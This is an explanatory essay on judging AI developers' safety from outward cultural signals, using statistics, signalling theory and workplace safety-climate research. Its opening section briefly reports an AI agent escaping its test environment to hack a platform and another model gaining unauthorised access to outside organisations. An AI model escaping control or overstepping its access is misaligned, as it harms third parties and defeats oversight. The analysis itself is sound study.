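# What outsiders can infer about an AI developer's safety from its visible culture

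## The question, the signals and what makes an inference valid

Outsiders often judge how safe an AI developer is from its visible culture: the names it uses, the claims it makes, the tone of the community around it, the pace of its releases, what it publishes about its own problems and who resigns. They do so because the better evidence, such as internal test results, security logs and the arguments that precede a launch, stays inside the company. Journalists, regulators and customers choosing a supplier all reason this way. People have long judged factories by what their workers say about them, and software projects by how they look on a code-hosting site. Researchers in those fields have checked some of these inferences against later accidents and breaches.

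In autumn 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had to make such a judgement about two companies. That summer an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and formally requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, summarising Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported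 that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The AI Office can demand answers, but a hospital choosing a chatbot supplier has only the voluntary documents and whatever else it can observe. It would need much more than that to judge a developer safe. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, lists what outsiders should be highly confident of before they treat a developer as no significant danger to others. They should be confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that a thief could cause one. They should also be confident that its statements about risks and about how customers use its systems are complete and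 accurate, that it has no plan to do harm, and that a change of plan would show early enough for others to act. Brundage thinks this is hard to demonstrate, partly because AI has so many uses and partly because the proof may give away security details, private data or trade secrets. He doesn't expect goodwill alone to be enough. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, similarly expects voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government to fall short as transparency grows more expensive.

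### The signals and the outcomes

A cultural signal is something an outsider can observe about how an organisation behaves or presents itself, and takes as a clue to its safety culture. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how the organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with other aims, such as meeting a launch date. Six signals come up often in arguments about AI developers.

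| Signal | What an outsider sees | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | A company, product or project changes its name | A trademark complaint or a merger |
| Hype | Promotion and public excitement that run ahead of demonstrated results | A good product that spreads fast |
| Community tone | How developers, contributors and users treat each other in public, above all when someone reports a problem | A sudden crowd of newcomers |
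| Release cadence | How often the developer publishes new versions or models | Automated testing that makes small updates cheap |
| Disclosure habits | What the developer publishes about its tests, policies and incidents, and how soon | A legal duty, or a nervous legal department |
| Staff departures | Who resigns, how many, and what they say on leaving | A better offer from a rival |

Nobody has to intend any of these as a message. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts every visible output of a developer as a candidate signal, including what it leaves unsaid, and points out that companies cannot choose which signals observers find informative. She also warns against defining a signal's meaning by the sender's intention, because any doubt about the meaning then becomes an accusation of bad faith. Even if a company fully believes its promotional claims,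 they may or may not go together with rushed testing.

The outcomes need defining as carefully as the signals. A security incident is a breach, leak or compromise of a developer's systems, code, users or data. The theft of a customer database is one, even if every model behaved as intended. A safety failure is harm or loss of control caused by what an AI system does, with or without an attacker. For example, a model might delete a customer's files while trying to tidy them. The Hugging Face case was a safety failure for OpenAI, which lost control of an agent, and a security incident for Hugging Face, which suffered a break-in.

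A signal may help predict one outcome but not another. Slow installation of security patches is a plausible sign of future breaches, but it is hard to see why it would indicate much about whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The departure of researchers who study such goals might help predict that problem but not breaches. Anyone who groups both outcomes as "safety problems" may dismiss a signal that predicts one of them well, or trust it to predict both because it predicts one.

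### How far a signal should move a judgement

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of AI developers have a serious incident in a given year. This is the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group before considering any signal. Suppose also that heavy hype appears in 60% of the developers that go on to have an incident and in 40% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the signal appears in the first group as in the second, which here is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5.

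In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 10 will have an incident. The signal appears in 6 of those 10 and in 36 of the other 90, so 42 developers show it and 6 of them will have an incident. Although most of the developers that have an incident show the signal, seeing it raises an outsider's estimate of the risk only from 10% to about 14%.

If the signal still appears in 60% of the developers that have incidents but in only 10% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 6. Only 9 of the 90 developers without incidents now show the signal, so the risk for a developer that shows it is 6 in 15, or 40%. The risk rises from 14% to 40% only because fewer developers without incidents show the signal. A remark such as "most of the companies that got hacked had been boasting" is therefore not enough to estimate the risk, because it leaves out what share of the companies that weren't hacked had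 also been boasting.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1.5 raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:6, which is the 14%. A ratio of 6 raises them to 6:9, which is the 40%. The result also depends heavily on the starting risk. If only 1% of developers have a serious incident in a year, a signal with a ratio of 6 raises the risk to just under 6%. That might justify a closer look at a supplier, but it would not justify calling the supplier unsafe.

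Outsiders usually combine several signals, such as hype, quick releases and a change of name, and treat each as adding to the case. That would be right if the signals were independent, meaning that showing one doesn't change the chance of showing another, both among developers that will fail and among those that will not. Two independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 6 each have a combined ratio of 36, which would raise the odds of failure from 1:9 to 36:9, a risk of 80%.

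But hype and fast releases may well have a common source, such as a race for funding. In the extreme case they always appear together, so seeing the second signal adds no information and the risk stays at 40%. More realistic cases fall in between. The second signal should be weighed by its likelihood ratio *among developers that already show the first*. Suppose 90% of the hyped developers that fail also release quickly, as do 60% of the hyped developers that do not fail. The second signal then has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 6, which makes the combined ratio 9 and the risk 50%. Multiplying the original ratios as if the signals were independent would have given a risk of 80%.

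### Why known incidents mislead

All of this assumes that someone can tell which developers had incidents. In practice people count the incidents they have heard about, and that number depends on four things:

known incidents = exposure × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

Exposure is the opportunity for incidents created by users, code, permissions and attackers' interest. The failure rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and is the only one of the four terms that describes how safely the firm works. Some incidents go unnoticed, and some that the firm notices never become public. The last term has to include disclosure by anyone, since a victim or a journalist may publish what the developer would have kept quiet.

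Consider two firms with the same exposure.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 10 | 20 |
| Share the firm detects | 80% | 50% |
| Share of detected incidents that become public | 75% | 20% |
| Known incidents | 6 | 2 |

The careful firm has half as many incidents as the other firm but three times as many known ones, so a customer who compares the public records will choose the wrong supplier. The comparison becomes more misleading as the careful firm grows. If it acquires five times as many users and nothing else changes, its known incidents rise from 6 to 30, and newspapers will probably describe a company losing control.

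A reporting effect is a difference in known incidents that comes from better detection or franker disclosure rather than more failures. Suppose two groups of developers fail and detect their failures equally often, but 75% of detected incidents become public in the group that publishes detailed safety reports and 20% in the group that does not. The group that publishes reports will seem to have nearly four times as many incidents. A researcher who used known incidents as the outcome would wrongly conclude that publishing safety reports is a warning sign.

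Exposure can also create a false link between a signal and an outcome through a confounder, a third factor that drives both. Popularity is the obvious candidate, because popular developers attract both excitement and attackers. In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 popular developers and 5 of 100 obscure ones have an incident. 80% of the popular developers and 20% of the obscure ones are heavily hyped, and hype has no connection with incidents within either group. Across all 200, hype is present for 25 of the 35 developers with incidents (71%) and 75 of the other 165 (45%). Hype therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 1.6, even though it has no bearing on how carefully anyone works.

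An outsider who knew only that a developer was hyped would be right to raise their estimate of its breach risk a little, because hyped developers tend to be popular. But popularity is usually easy to look up, and once the outsider knows it, hype adds nothing. The developer also has no reason to expect fewer breaches from toning down its marketing. Studies that adjust for size and popularity are therefore more useful for judging a particular firm than studies that report a raw correlation.

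### When a signal can carry information at all

Developers know that outsiders are watching, and an unsafe developer has good reason to look safe. A careless company can say "We take safety seriously" as easily as a careful one, so both will say it.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a sign can remain informative despite this. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see their education. Spence assumed two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Reaching an education level of *y* costs the less productive worker *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

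The less productive worker will not get the education if the higher wage minus the cost of education is below the wage available without any, that is, if 2 − *y\** < 1. The more productive worker will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2. Education then sorts the workers perfectly, even though it makes nobody in the example more productive. The employer learns nothing if the threshold is 0.8, because everybody gets the education, or if it is 2.5, because nobody does.

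A costly signal here means an action that is easier for a safe organisation than for an unsafe one, which lets outsiders tell them apart. Expense alone is not enough. An outside security audit is a reasonable candidate, because a developer with orderly records and patched systems can pass it with modest effort, while a disorderly one must first fix its records and systems. A large donation to safety research is a worse candidate. It may cost far more than the audit, but a rich careless company can afford it as easily as a rich careful one.

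Spence noted that education might be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, since its difficulty can depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, an audit of password practices could help outsiders tell which developers are prone to security incidents but not which are prone to safety failures. Two other features of Spence's model fit AI developers less well. First, his employers hire repeatedly, see how each worker turns out and correct their beliefs. Outsiders have few serious AI incidents to learn from and hear of only some of them, so a mistaken belief about a signal can last a long time. Second, his applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers are few and constantly watched, so they have more to lose by being caught in a lie, and their unsupported statements may deserve slightly more credit than an applicant's.

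Even a good signal tends to lose its value once people make it a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose that 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones publish a safety framework, a policy on testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. A careful developer is then four times as likely to publish one as a careless developer. If large customers begin to demand a framework before they sign a contract, the shares might rise to 95% and 90%, and the ratio would fall almost to 1. Some careless firms may have improved in the process, which would be good, but the document would no longer help outsiders identify them. Rosenstock discusses the same problem as gamification, and asks how hard any proposed signal is to send without doing what it stands for. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example, because their software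 detected emissions tests and cut emissions while the tests lasted.

That was deliberate fraud, but appearance and practice much more often diverge without deceit. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt offices, policies and procedures largely because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work, and they often hinder it. Organisations respond by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policies on display while letting daily work depart from them. Goals become vague, inspections become ceremonial, and people settle practical problems informally. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals come to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

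Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper and differ widely in what they do. If that is true of AI developers, comparing their published policies is a poor way to compare their safety. They also expected this decoupling of policy from practice mainly where output is hard to evaluate, which seems true of only part of what AI developers do. Buyers can try out a model's abilities in an afternoon, but almost nobody can check whether the developer has made a rare disaster less likely, so the theory predicts a wider gap between policy and practice in safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of what companies did after promising the US government safer conduct, also calls for clearly defined commitments and public verification.

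Decoupling can also mean that an organisation's practice is better than its formal structure suggests. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who believe in an organisation's public commitments often work hard behind the scenes to get things right, sometimes in breach of the formal rules. A developer with thin paperwork may have engineers who test scrupulously, but outsiders see only the paperwork.

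### Costly signals among AI developers

The fullest attempt to apply costly signals to AI companies is *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines costly signals more loosely than Spence did, as statements or actions that will lose the sender political standing, reputation or money if it backs down. It distinguishes four mechanisms. A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, so that breaking the promise would embarrass it. It incurs sunk costs when it builds expensive testing facilities at the outset. Installment costs come later, such as the cost of continuing to verify a system. Reducible costs come up front, but the developer can recover them over time, as it might after investing in models that are easier to interpret.

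These mechanisms do not all meet Spence's condition. Tying hands comes closest, because a company that expects to break a promise has more to lose by making it, provided that somebody notices the breach and punishes it. A testing facility costs a careful company and a careless one about the same, so building one distinguishes them only if the careful company benefits more, for instance because it intends to use the facility.

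CSET's private-sector case study compares a decision by OpenAI with one by Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, setting out the model's risks and the tests it had gone through. Researchers welcomed the document, but it did little for OpenAI's wider reputation for safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview of technology already in circulation. Its success alarmed competitors into speeding up their own launches, and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. An action that nobody designed as a signal drowned out one that somebody had. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The report treated the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety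 more credible. (One of the report's authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

The Claude example is weaker than it looks. Forgone revenue is a real cost, but the inference holds only if delay costs a careful company less than a careless one. A company with an unfinished product, or few customers waiting for it, also loses little by delaying, and outsiders cannot easily tell it from a careful one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* partly concedes this, noting that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Rosenstock adds that a signal expensive enough to be convincing may leave a company unable to compete.

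Committing in advance can reduce how costly a signal needs to be. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a theoretical paper about states that want to discourage an attack, starts from the usual result that a signal must be costly enough to deter imitators. It concludes that if a state can bind itself beforehand, for instance by law, to a rule for when it will signal, the smallest available cost is enough. In some cases, the state that takes no costly action is even the more resolute one, which reverses the usual reading. It is uncertain how far this applies to companies, which can usually rewrite their own policies. A statute that fixed what developers must report, and when, would be closer to the binding commitment the paper assumes than a voluntary framework is.

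The remaining problem is that signals can become less reliable over time. Signalling models normally assume that the sender's character stays fixed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They question this assumption because decision-makers can be replaced or change their aims, which they call the type shift problem. They also describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty large enough to keep a promise today may be trivial compared with the gains from breaking it once the technology is more powerful. Their argument concerns states, but companies change leaders more easily than countries do, and competition changes how much a company would gain by breaking a promise.

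Anthropic's later record shows how hard such signals are to interpret. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access, because it considered the model's cybersecurity abilities too dangerous for general release. That is a larger sacrifice of the kind CSET had praised. But Anthropic has also amended one of its core safety principles as competition grew. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Whether or not she is right, for a customer in late 2026 the decision to hold back the first Claude is evidence about the people who ran the company at the time, under the competition they faced,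 and it should count for less each year.

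## Workplace surveys: does safety culture predict accidents?

An outsider who treats hype or resignations as a warning assumes that they reflect the developer's safety culture and that this culture affects how often things go wrong. The first assumption hardly matters if the second is false. Psychologists have tested the second assumption in factories, hospitals and power stations, where they can question workers directly and then count accidents.

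Workplace surveys of safety culture usually measure safety climate, which is what employees say about how much safety counts where they work. Employees rate how strongly they agree that, for example, safety comes before production targets, or that they could admit a mistake to their supervisor without fear. Researchers can use each person's score alone or average the scores of a team, plant or company. The average matters more to someone judging a whole organisation.

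### Safety climate and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between safety climate and accidents and injuries was only −0.14 for individual workers, but −0.39 for groups. The negative sign means that a better climate went with fewer accidents and injuries. Averaging a group's answers probably helps because it cancels out differences between cheerful and gloomy workers. A single worker may also go years without an injury whatever the climate, whereas a group has enough injuries to compare. The best personality measures, including conscientiousness, reached only −0.26.

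However, most of these studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, often using injuries that had already happened, so they can't show that a survey predicts accidents. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated retrospective studies, which compare the survey with earlier injuries, from prospective ones, which compare it with later injuries.

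| Comparison | Correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual climate and accidents, mostly measured together (Christian and colleagues) | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
| Group climate and accidents, mostly measured together (Christian and colleagues) | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |
| Earlier injuries and individual climate (Beus and colleagues) | −0.16 | 32 samples, 16,011 people |
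| Earlier injuries and group climate (Beus and colleagues) | −0.29 | 10 samples, 251 groups |
| Group climate and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.24 | 11 samples, 448 groups |

Only the last row bears on prediction. Suppose someone ranks 200 work groups by climate and later by injuries, and both measures roughly follow a bell curve. With a correlation of −0.24, about 58 of the 100 groups with the worse climate would land in the worse half for injuries, compared with about 42 of the 100 with the better climate. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, slightly lower than that of the invented hype signal that raised a 10% risk to 14%. So culture does predict injuries, but even a survey of insiders leaves most of the uncertainty in place, and the clues available to outsiders will normally predict less well.

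Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could vary around the average from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so climate may predict nothing in some workplaces. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, perhaps because managers, equipment and the climate itself change. A two-year-old survey may therefore be a poor guide to a company that has since doubled in size.

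Perceived management commitment to safety was the strongest predictor of later injuries, with higher commitment linked to fewer injuries (a correlation of −0.30). Groups that gave higher ratings to their safety procedures or safety communication had slightly more injuries afterwards (0.19 for each), but each of these two figures rests on only 96 groups and could easily be chance. An outsider can usually read a company's procedures but cannot easily see whether its managers mean them, and these results give no reason to think that the procedures are a good substitute for knowing how committed the managers are.

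*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), the largest of the three main meta-analyses, pooled 203 samples with 186,440 people. The job demand that best explained differences in safety, such as physical hazards or complicated work, varied by industry, but a supportive environment explained the most in every industry. This gives some hope that the finding would hold in an industry nobody has surveyed. However, a supportive environment is a broader idea than safety climate, and people in a friendly workplace can still be careless about safety.

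### How accidents change the answers

The retrospective correlations may partly reflect how accidents change workers' opinions of management. If a machine breaks a colleague's arm, the rest of the team will probably reconsider whether management cares about safety, and report a poor climate when surveyed a month later. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the poor climate caused the accident.

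Prospective studies avoid only the simplest version of this mistake. Suppose a plant has old, dangerous machinery that injures people this year, which lowers the survey scores, and injures people again next year. The scores will then predict next year's injuries even if culture had no effect on either. Some questionnaires add to the problem by asking how risky the job is. Beus and colleagues point out that firefighting is risky even under the best management, so such questions measure the hazard as well as the safety climate. They found that these questions strengthened the link between scores and past injuries.

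Someone who only wants to forecast accidents might not need to know why the survey scores work, but they do need to know whether the scores add anything to the accident record, which is often easier to obtain. Similarly, if an AI developer's staff complain publicly after a serious incident, the incident and the complaints may amount to only one piece of evidence.

Studies that follow the same workplaces over time have had mixed results. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises several. In one five-year study, group climate predicted workers' motivation, which affected how safely they behaved, and behaviour predicted accidents in the following year. Climate did not predict those accidents directly. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found correlations in the expected direction, but the sample was too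 small to rule out chance. A study within one manufacturing company found that climate predicted minor injuries over the next five months.

### Nuclear plants and accidents that injure nobody

Injuries are a doubtful stand-in for the failures people fear from AI, because a fall on the stairs and an explosion that destroys the plant may have quite different causes. Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied events closer to the explosion. They matched surveys from industrial sites with records of fires, explosions and chemical releases in the year before and the year after. Employees' ratings of routine housekeeping were related to releases in both years.

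The nuclear study went further by covering nearly a whole industry and using measures of how the plants themselves performed. In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take part. They received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. They averaged the answers to 60 questions by site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Seven of the 11 appear below. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.

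| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey, 2010 | Correlation with survey, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that pointed to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human errors | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
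| Accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since 7 of the 11 performance measures for the following year correlated significantly with the overall survey score. The individual correlations are less reliable, because Morrow and colleagues also split the survey into nine topics and tested 220 correlations in all. About 11 of those would look significant even if culture had nothing to do with performance. They also didn't adjust for how well each plant had performed before the survey, so poor construction could explain both a plant's low scores and its later shutdowns.

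Accidents to staff had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year, which is odd because they are the outcome closest to the one in the meta-analyses. The most likely explanation is that there were too few accidents to show a correlation. The average was 0.1 per 200,000 hours worked, or about one a year at a plant with 1,000 full-time workers. At that rate, the difference between a plant with none and a plant with two is mostly luck.

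Some questions were much more informative than others. Plants where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude", the habit of noticing and reporting conditions that could affect safety, had more complaints to the regulator in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). Questions about personal responsibility predicted little. Their average answer was 6.5 out of 7, because nearly everyone agrees that raising safety concerns is part of their job.

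### The hospital units that recorded more errors

All of these studies count recorded incidents, and those counts depend on detection and disclosure as well as on how safely people work. Such counts at first misled Edmondson in her 1996 study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer mistakes with drugs, because giving a drug takes a team. Her paper opens with a patient who was given lidocaine instead of heparin after heart surgery. At least six professionals had shared responsibility for his care before an evening nurse noticed the wrong bag.

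She studied eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists (55% of those she approached) answered a survey about their unit. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes.

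The units with better scores had more detected errors. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and its correlation with the quality of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74. The correlations with working relationships and with how well staff thought the unit performed were almost the same. Good managers may have caused more mistakes, but it seems more likely that their staff were more willing to reveal them.

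The evidence favours the second explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that the investigators also found in the charts, and the lower figure could be chance with eight units. Harmful drug reactions that nobody could have prevented were unrelated to the survey scores, so the better units weren't simply treating patients who reacted badly to drugs. The second researcher's ranking also matched the error rates closely, except for one unit.

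The interviews help explain why. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient felt that her manager put her on trial. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers in punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. A later survey of 924 nurses at one American medical centre, *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses*, also linked a better safety climate to more error reporting.

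Edmondson had no measure of the true number of errors, so she did not show that the open units made fewer. She said that in most real workplaces nobody can separate actual errors from detected ones. The study is also very small, but it shows that a tenfold difference in recorded errors need not mean a tenfold difference in safety. A regulator that ranked the eight units by recorded errors might well have sent its inspectors to the best-led one, and every other manager would have learned not to report errors.

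The effect also complicates the injury studies, since Beus and colleagues cite an American audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. If workers in good climates report more of their injuries, the true link between climate and safety is stronger than the published correlations. But frightened workers may both hide their injuries and give their managers high marks in the survey, which would make a bad workplace look good on both measures. Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation for groups when the injuries came from medical and official records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own (−0.21). This is mildly reassuring, although only two samples used workers' own reports, and official records miss injuries too.

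Units of the same hospital differed greatly, and Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that she had found a feature of small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, rather than of an organisation's culture. An AI developer may likewise have an open security team and a frightened product team, and outsiders who hear from only one of them could misjudge the company.

### Software teams

In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information, especially bad news. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information for personal power, punish whoever brings bad news and look for a scapegoat after a failure. A bureaucratic organisation runs on rules and departmental boundaries, so bad news tends to get stuck. In a generative organisation, people focus on the mission, look for problems, share responsibility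 and investigate failures. Edmondson's most authoritarian unit resembles the pathological type, and her most open unit resembles the generative type.

This typology reached the software industry through DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys people who build and run software. DORA asks respondents how far they agree with statements based on Westrum's generative type, such as "failure leads to inquiry". It also asks how often their team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause a failure and how quickly the team restores service. In the book *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim concluded from these surveys that a generative culture predicts better software delivery.

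DORA's surveys are the closest of this research to the daily work of an AI developer, but they "predict" results in a weaker sense than the prospective injury studies do. The same person describes the culture and the results in the same questionnaire, so someone who likes their team may rate both generously. The surveys need not measure any later outcome. Christian and colleagues found no clear sign that self-reporting inflates correlations in safety research, but an injury is fairly definite, whereas people can disagree about whether a software change "failed". Edmondson's problem also arises, because a team that hides its failures may not know how many it has. The surveys are good evidence that people in open teams think their software works well, but weaker evidence that those teams have fewer security incidents.

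### Culture as an explanation after the fact

A sceptic might object that investigators always find a bad culture after a disaster. The nuclear industry adopted the term "safety culture" after Chernobyl, and investigators have since applied it to the Texas City refinery explosion, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and other disasters. In *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a National Academies committee concluded that the lack of a strong safety culture had contributed to the accident, although its brief did not mention the subject.

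These investigations may be right, but they start from the disaster and work backwards. Someone searching the records of a destroyed plant will find ignored memos and missed deadlines. They would probably also find some at a plant that never had an accident, but nobody commissions that inquiry, so there is no way to calculate a likelihood ratio.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the lessons of past disasters to AI. They list warning signs such as permanent rush, weak internal controls and a culture in which nobody wants bad news, and say that these are widespread in the information technology sector. If most companies show these signs, the signs may be good reasons to reform the sector, but they are poor predictors of which company will fail.

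The second part of the objection is that nobody knows how much a one-point rise in a survey score reduces the chance of a meltdown. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails and include that figure in a calculation of a plant's overall risk, but culture is not a component with a failure rate. An older review by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found a widespread belief that safety culture matters, but more evidence for it in chemical plants than in nuclear ones. The review still called for reliable indicators. Kroll and colleagues would reply that the engineer's calculation is itself misleading, because accidents can happen when every component works as designed. They may well be right about accidents, but their argument doesn't show how much a better survey score reduces risk.

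Prospective studies answer this objection better, because their researchers measured the culture before the injuries happened. Zohar (2014), a psychologist who helped to create this field, cites meta-analyses in which safety climate was at least as closely related to safety outcomes as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. That makes it unreasonable to dismiss culture as a story people tell after accidents. But many of the underlying studies compared safety climate with accidents that had already happened, and safety climate could match the other indicators and still be a weak one if they are weak too. The evidence justifies inspecting a plant after poor survey results, but not predicting a particular disaster from them.

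### From factories to AI developers

Industrial researchers could reach even this modest conclusion only because minor injuries such as cuts, falls and burns are common enough for hundreds of work groups to produce usable statistics within a year. Severe AI failures are rare, and only a few companies train the most capable models. If the true correlation between safety climate and failures were −0.24, a researcher would need about 130 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. With ten companies, even a strong relationship could easily be mistaken for chance.

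A developer could get round this by comparing its own teams and counting smaller events, such as leaked passwords, agents that exceed their permissions and releases that engineers have to withdraw. Nuclear researchers similarly study unplanned shutdowns instead of meltdowns. To avoid Edmondson's problem, the developer would need to run the same automatic checks on every team's systems, since counting voluntary reports would make the teams that report honestly look less safe.

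The small events might still have different causes from the large ones. Careless handling of passwords probably does indicate a higher risk of a serious breach, but it is much less clear that any common mishap resembles a model that conceals its aims from the people testing it. Employees may not know how safe their company is either. Factory workers see the hazards and suffer the injuries, so their opinion of the safety measures rests on experience. Much of the harm from an AI system would fall on strangers, perhaps years later, and employees who sincerely rate their company's safety highly may never have seen its precautions tested.

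No AI developer appears to have published a safety-climate survey of its staff. Such a survey would be useful, particularly if an outside body chose the respondents at random, as the nuclear researchers did, and published the results, favorable or not. Until then, outsiders who want to know what employees think have to rely on what employees post on review sites such as Glassdoor or say when they leave.

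## Employee reviews, resignations and public warnings

People who post on Glassdoor or resign with an open letter have chosen to speak, so they are not a representative sample of their colleagues. But they have worked inside the company, and their public statements are the closest an outsider can get to a survey of its safety culture. Researchers have compared employee reviews with later misconduct at thousands of companies. There are too few AI developers to do the same with resignations, so outsiders have to judge each one by who is speaking and what exactly they allege.

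### Star ratings and accounting fraud

Glassdoor publishes anonymous ratings of employers, from one to five stars. It asks people to rate an employer before they use its job search, which brings in some reviewers who have no grievance. Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017), in *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, matched 1,112,476 ratings from 2008 to 2015 with records of financial misreporting. Their sample contained 14,282 firm-years, each of which is one company in one year, from 3,983 companies. (Their summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting*, mistakenly gives 14,282 as the number of companies.)

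Companies with lower employee ratings were more likely to face fraud enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Ratings from the year of the fraud and the year before it predicted enforcement, but ratings from the year after did not. The researchers suggest that managers who are missing their targets first pressure their staff, making them unhappy, and then falsify the accounts.

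Lower ratings are still associated with only a small increase in risk. A rating one star lower in the year before a fraud was associated with about 38% higher odds of enforcement, but enforcement is so rare that this would raise the risk from about 6 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000. The estimate is also shaky, because the paper's summary statistics imply only about eight firm-years with enforcement, far too few for a model with 13 explanatory variables. The researchers also tested shareholder lawsuits, which affected 2.5% of firm-years, or roughly 350 cases, and found that a rating one star lower was associated with only about 4% higher odds.

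Many of the ratings were also based on very few reviews. The median company had three in 2008 and 11 in 2015, so one angry former employee could change its score considerably.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy employees may be more likely to blow the whistle, in which case low ratings predict which companies get caught rather than which commit fraud. A similar reporting effect made Edmondson's best-led hospital units look the most dangerous, but in this case failures would be reported more often at unhappy workplaces.

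### What the words add to the stars

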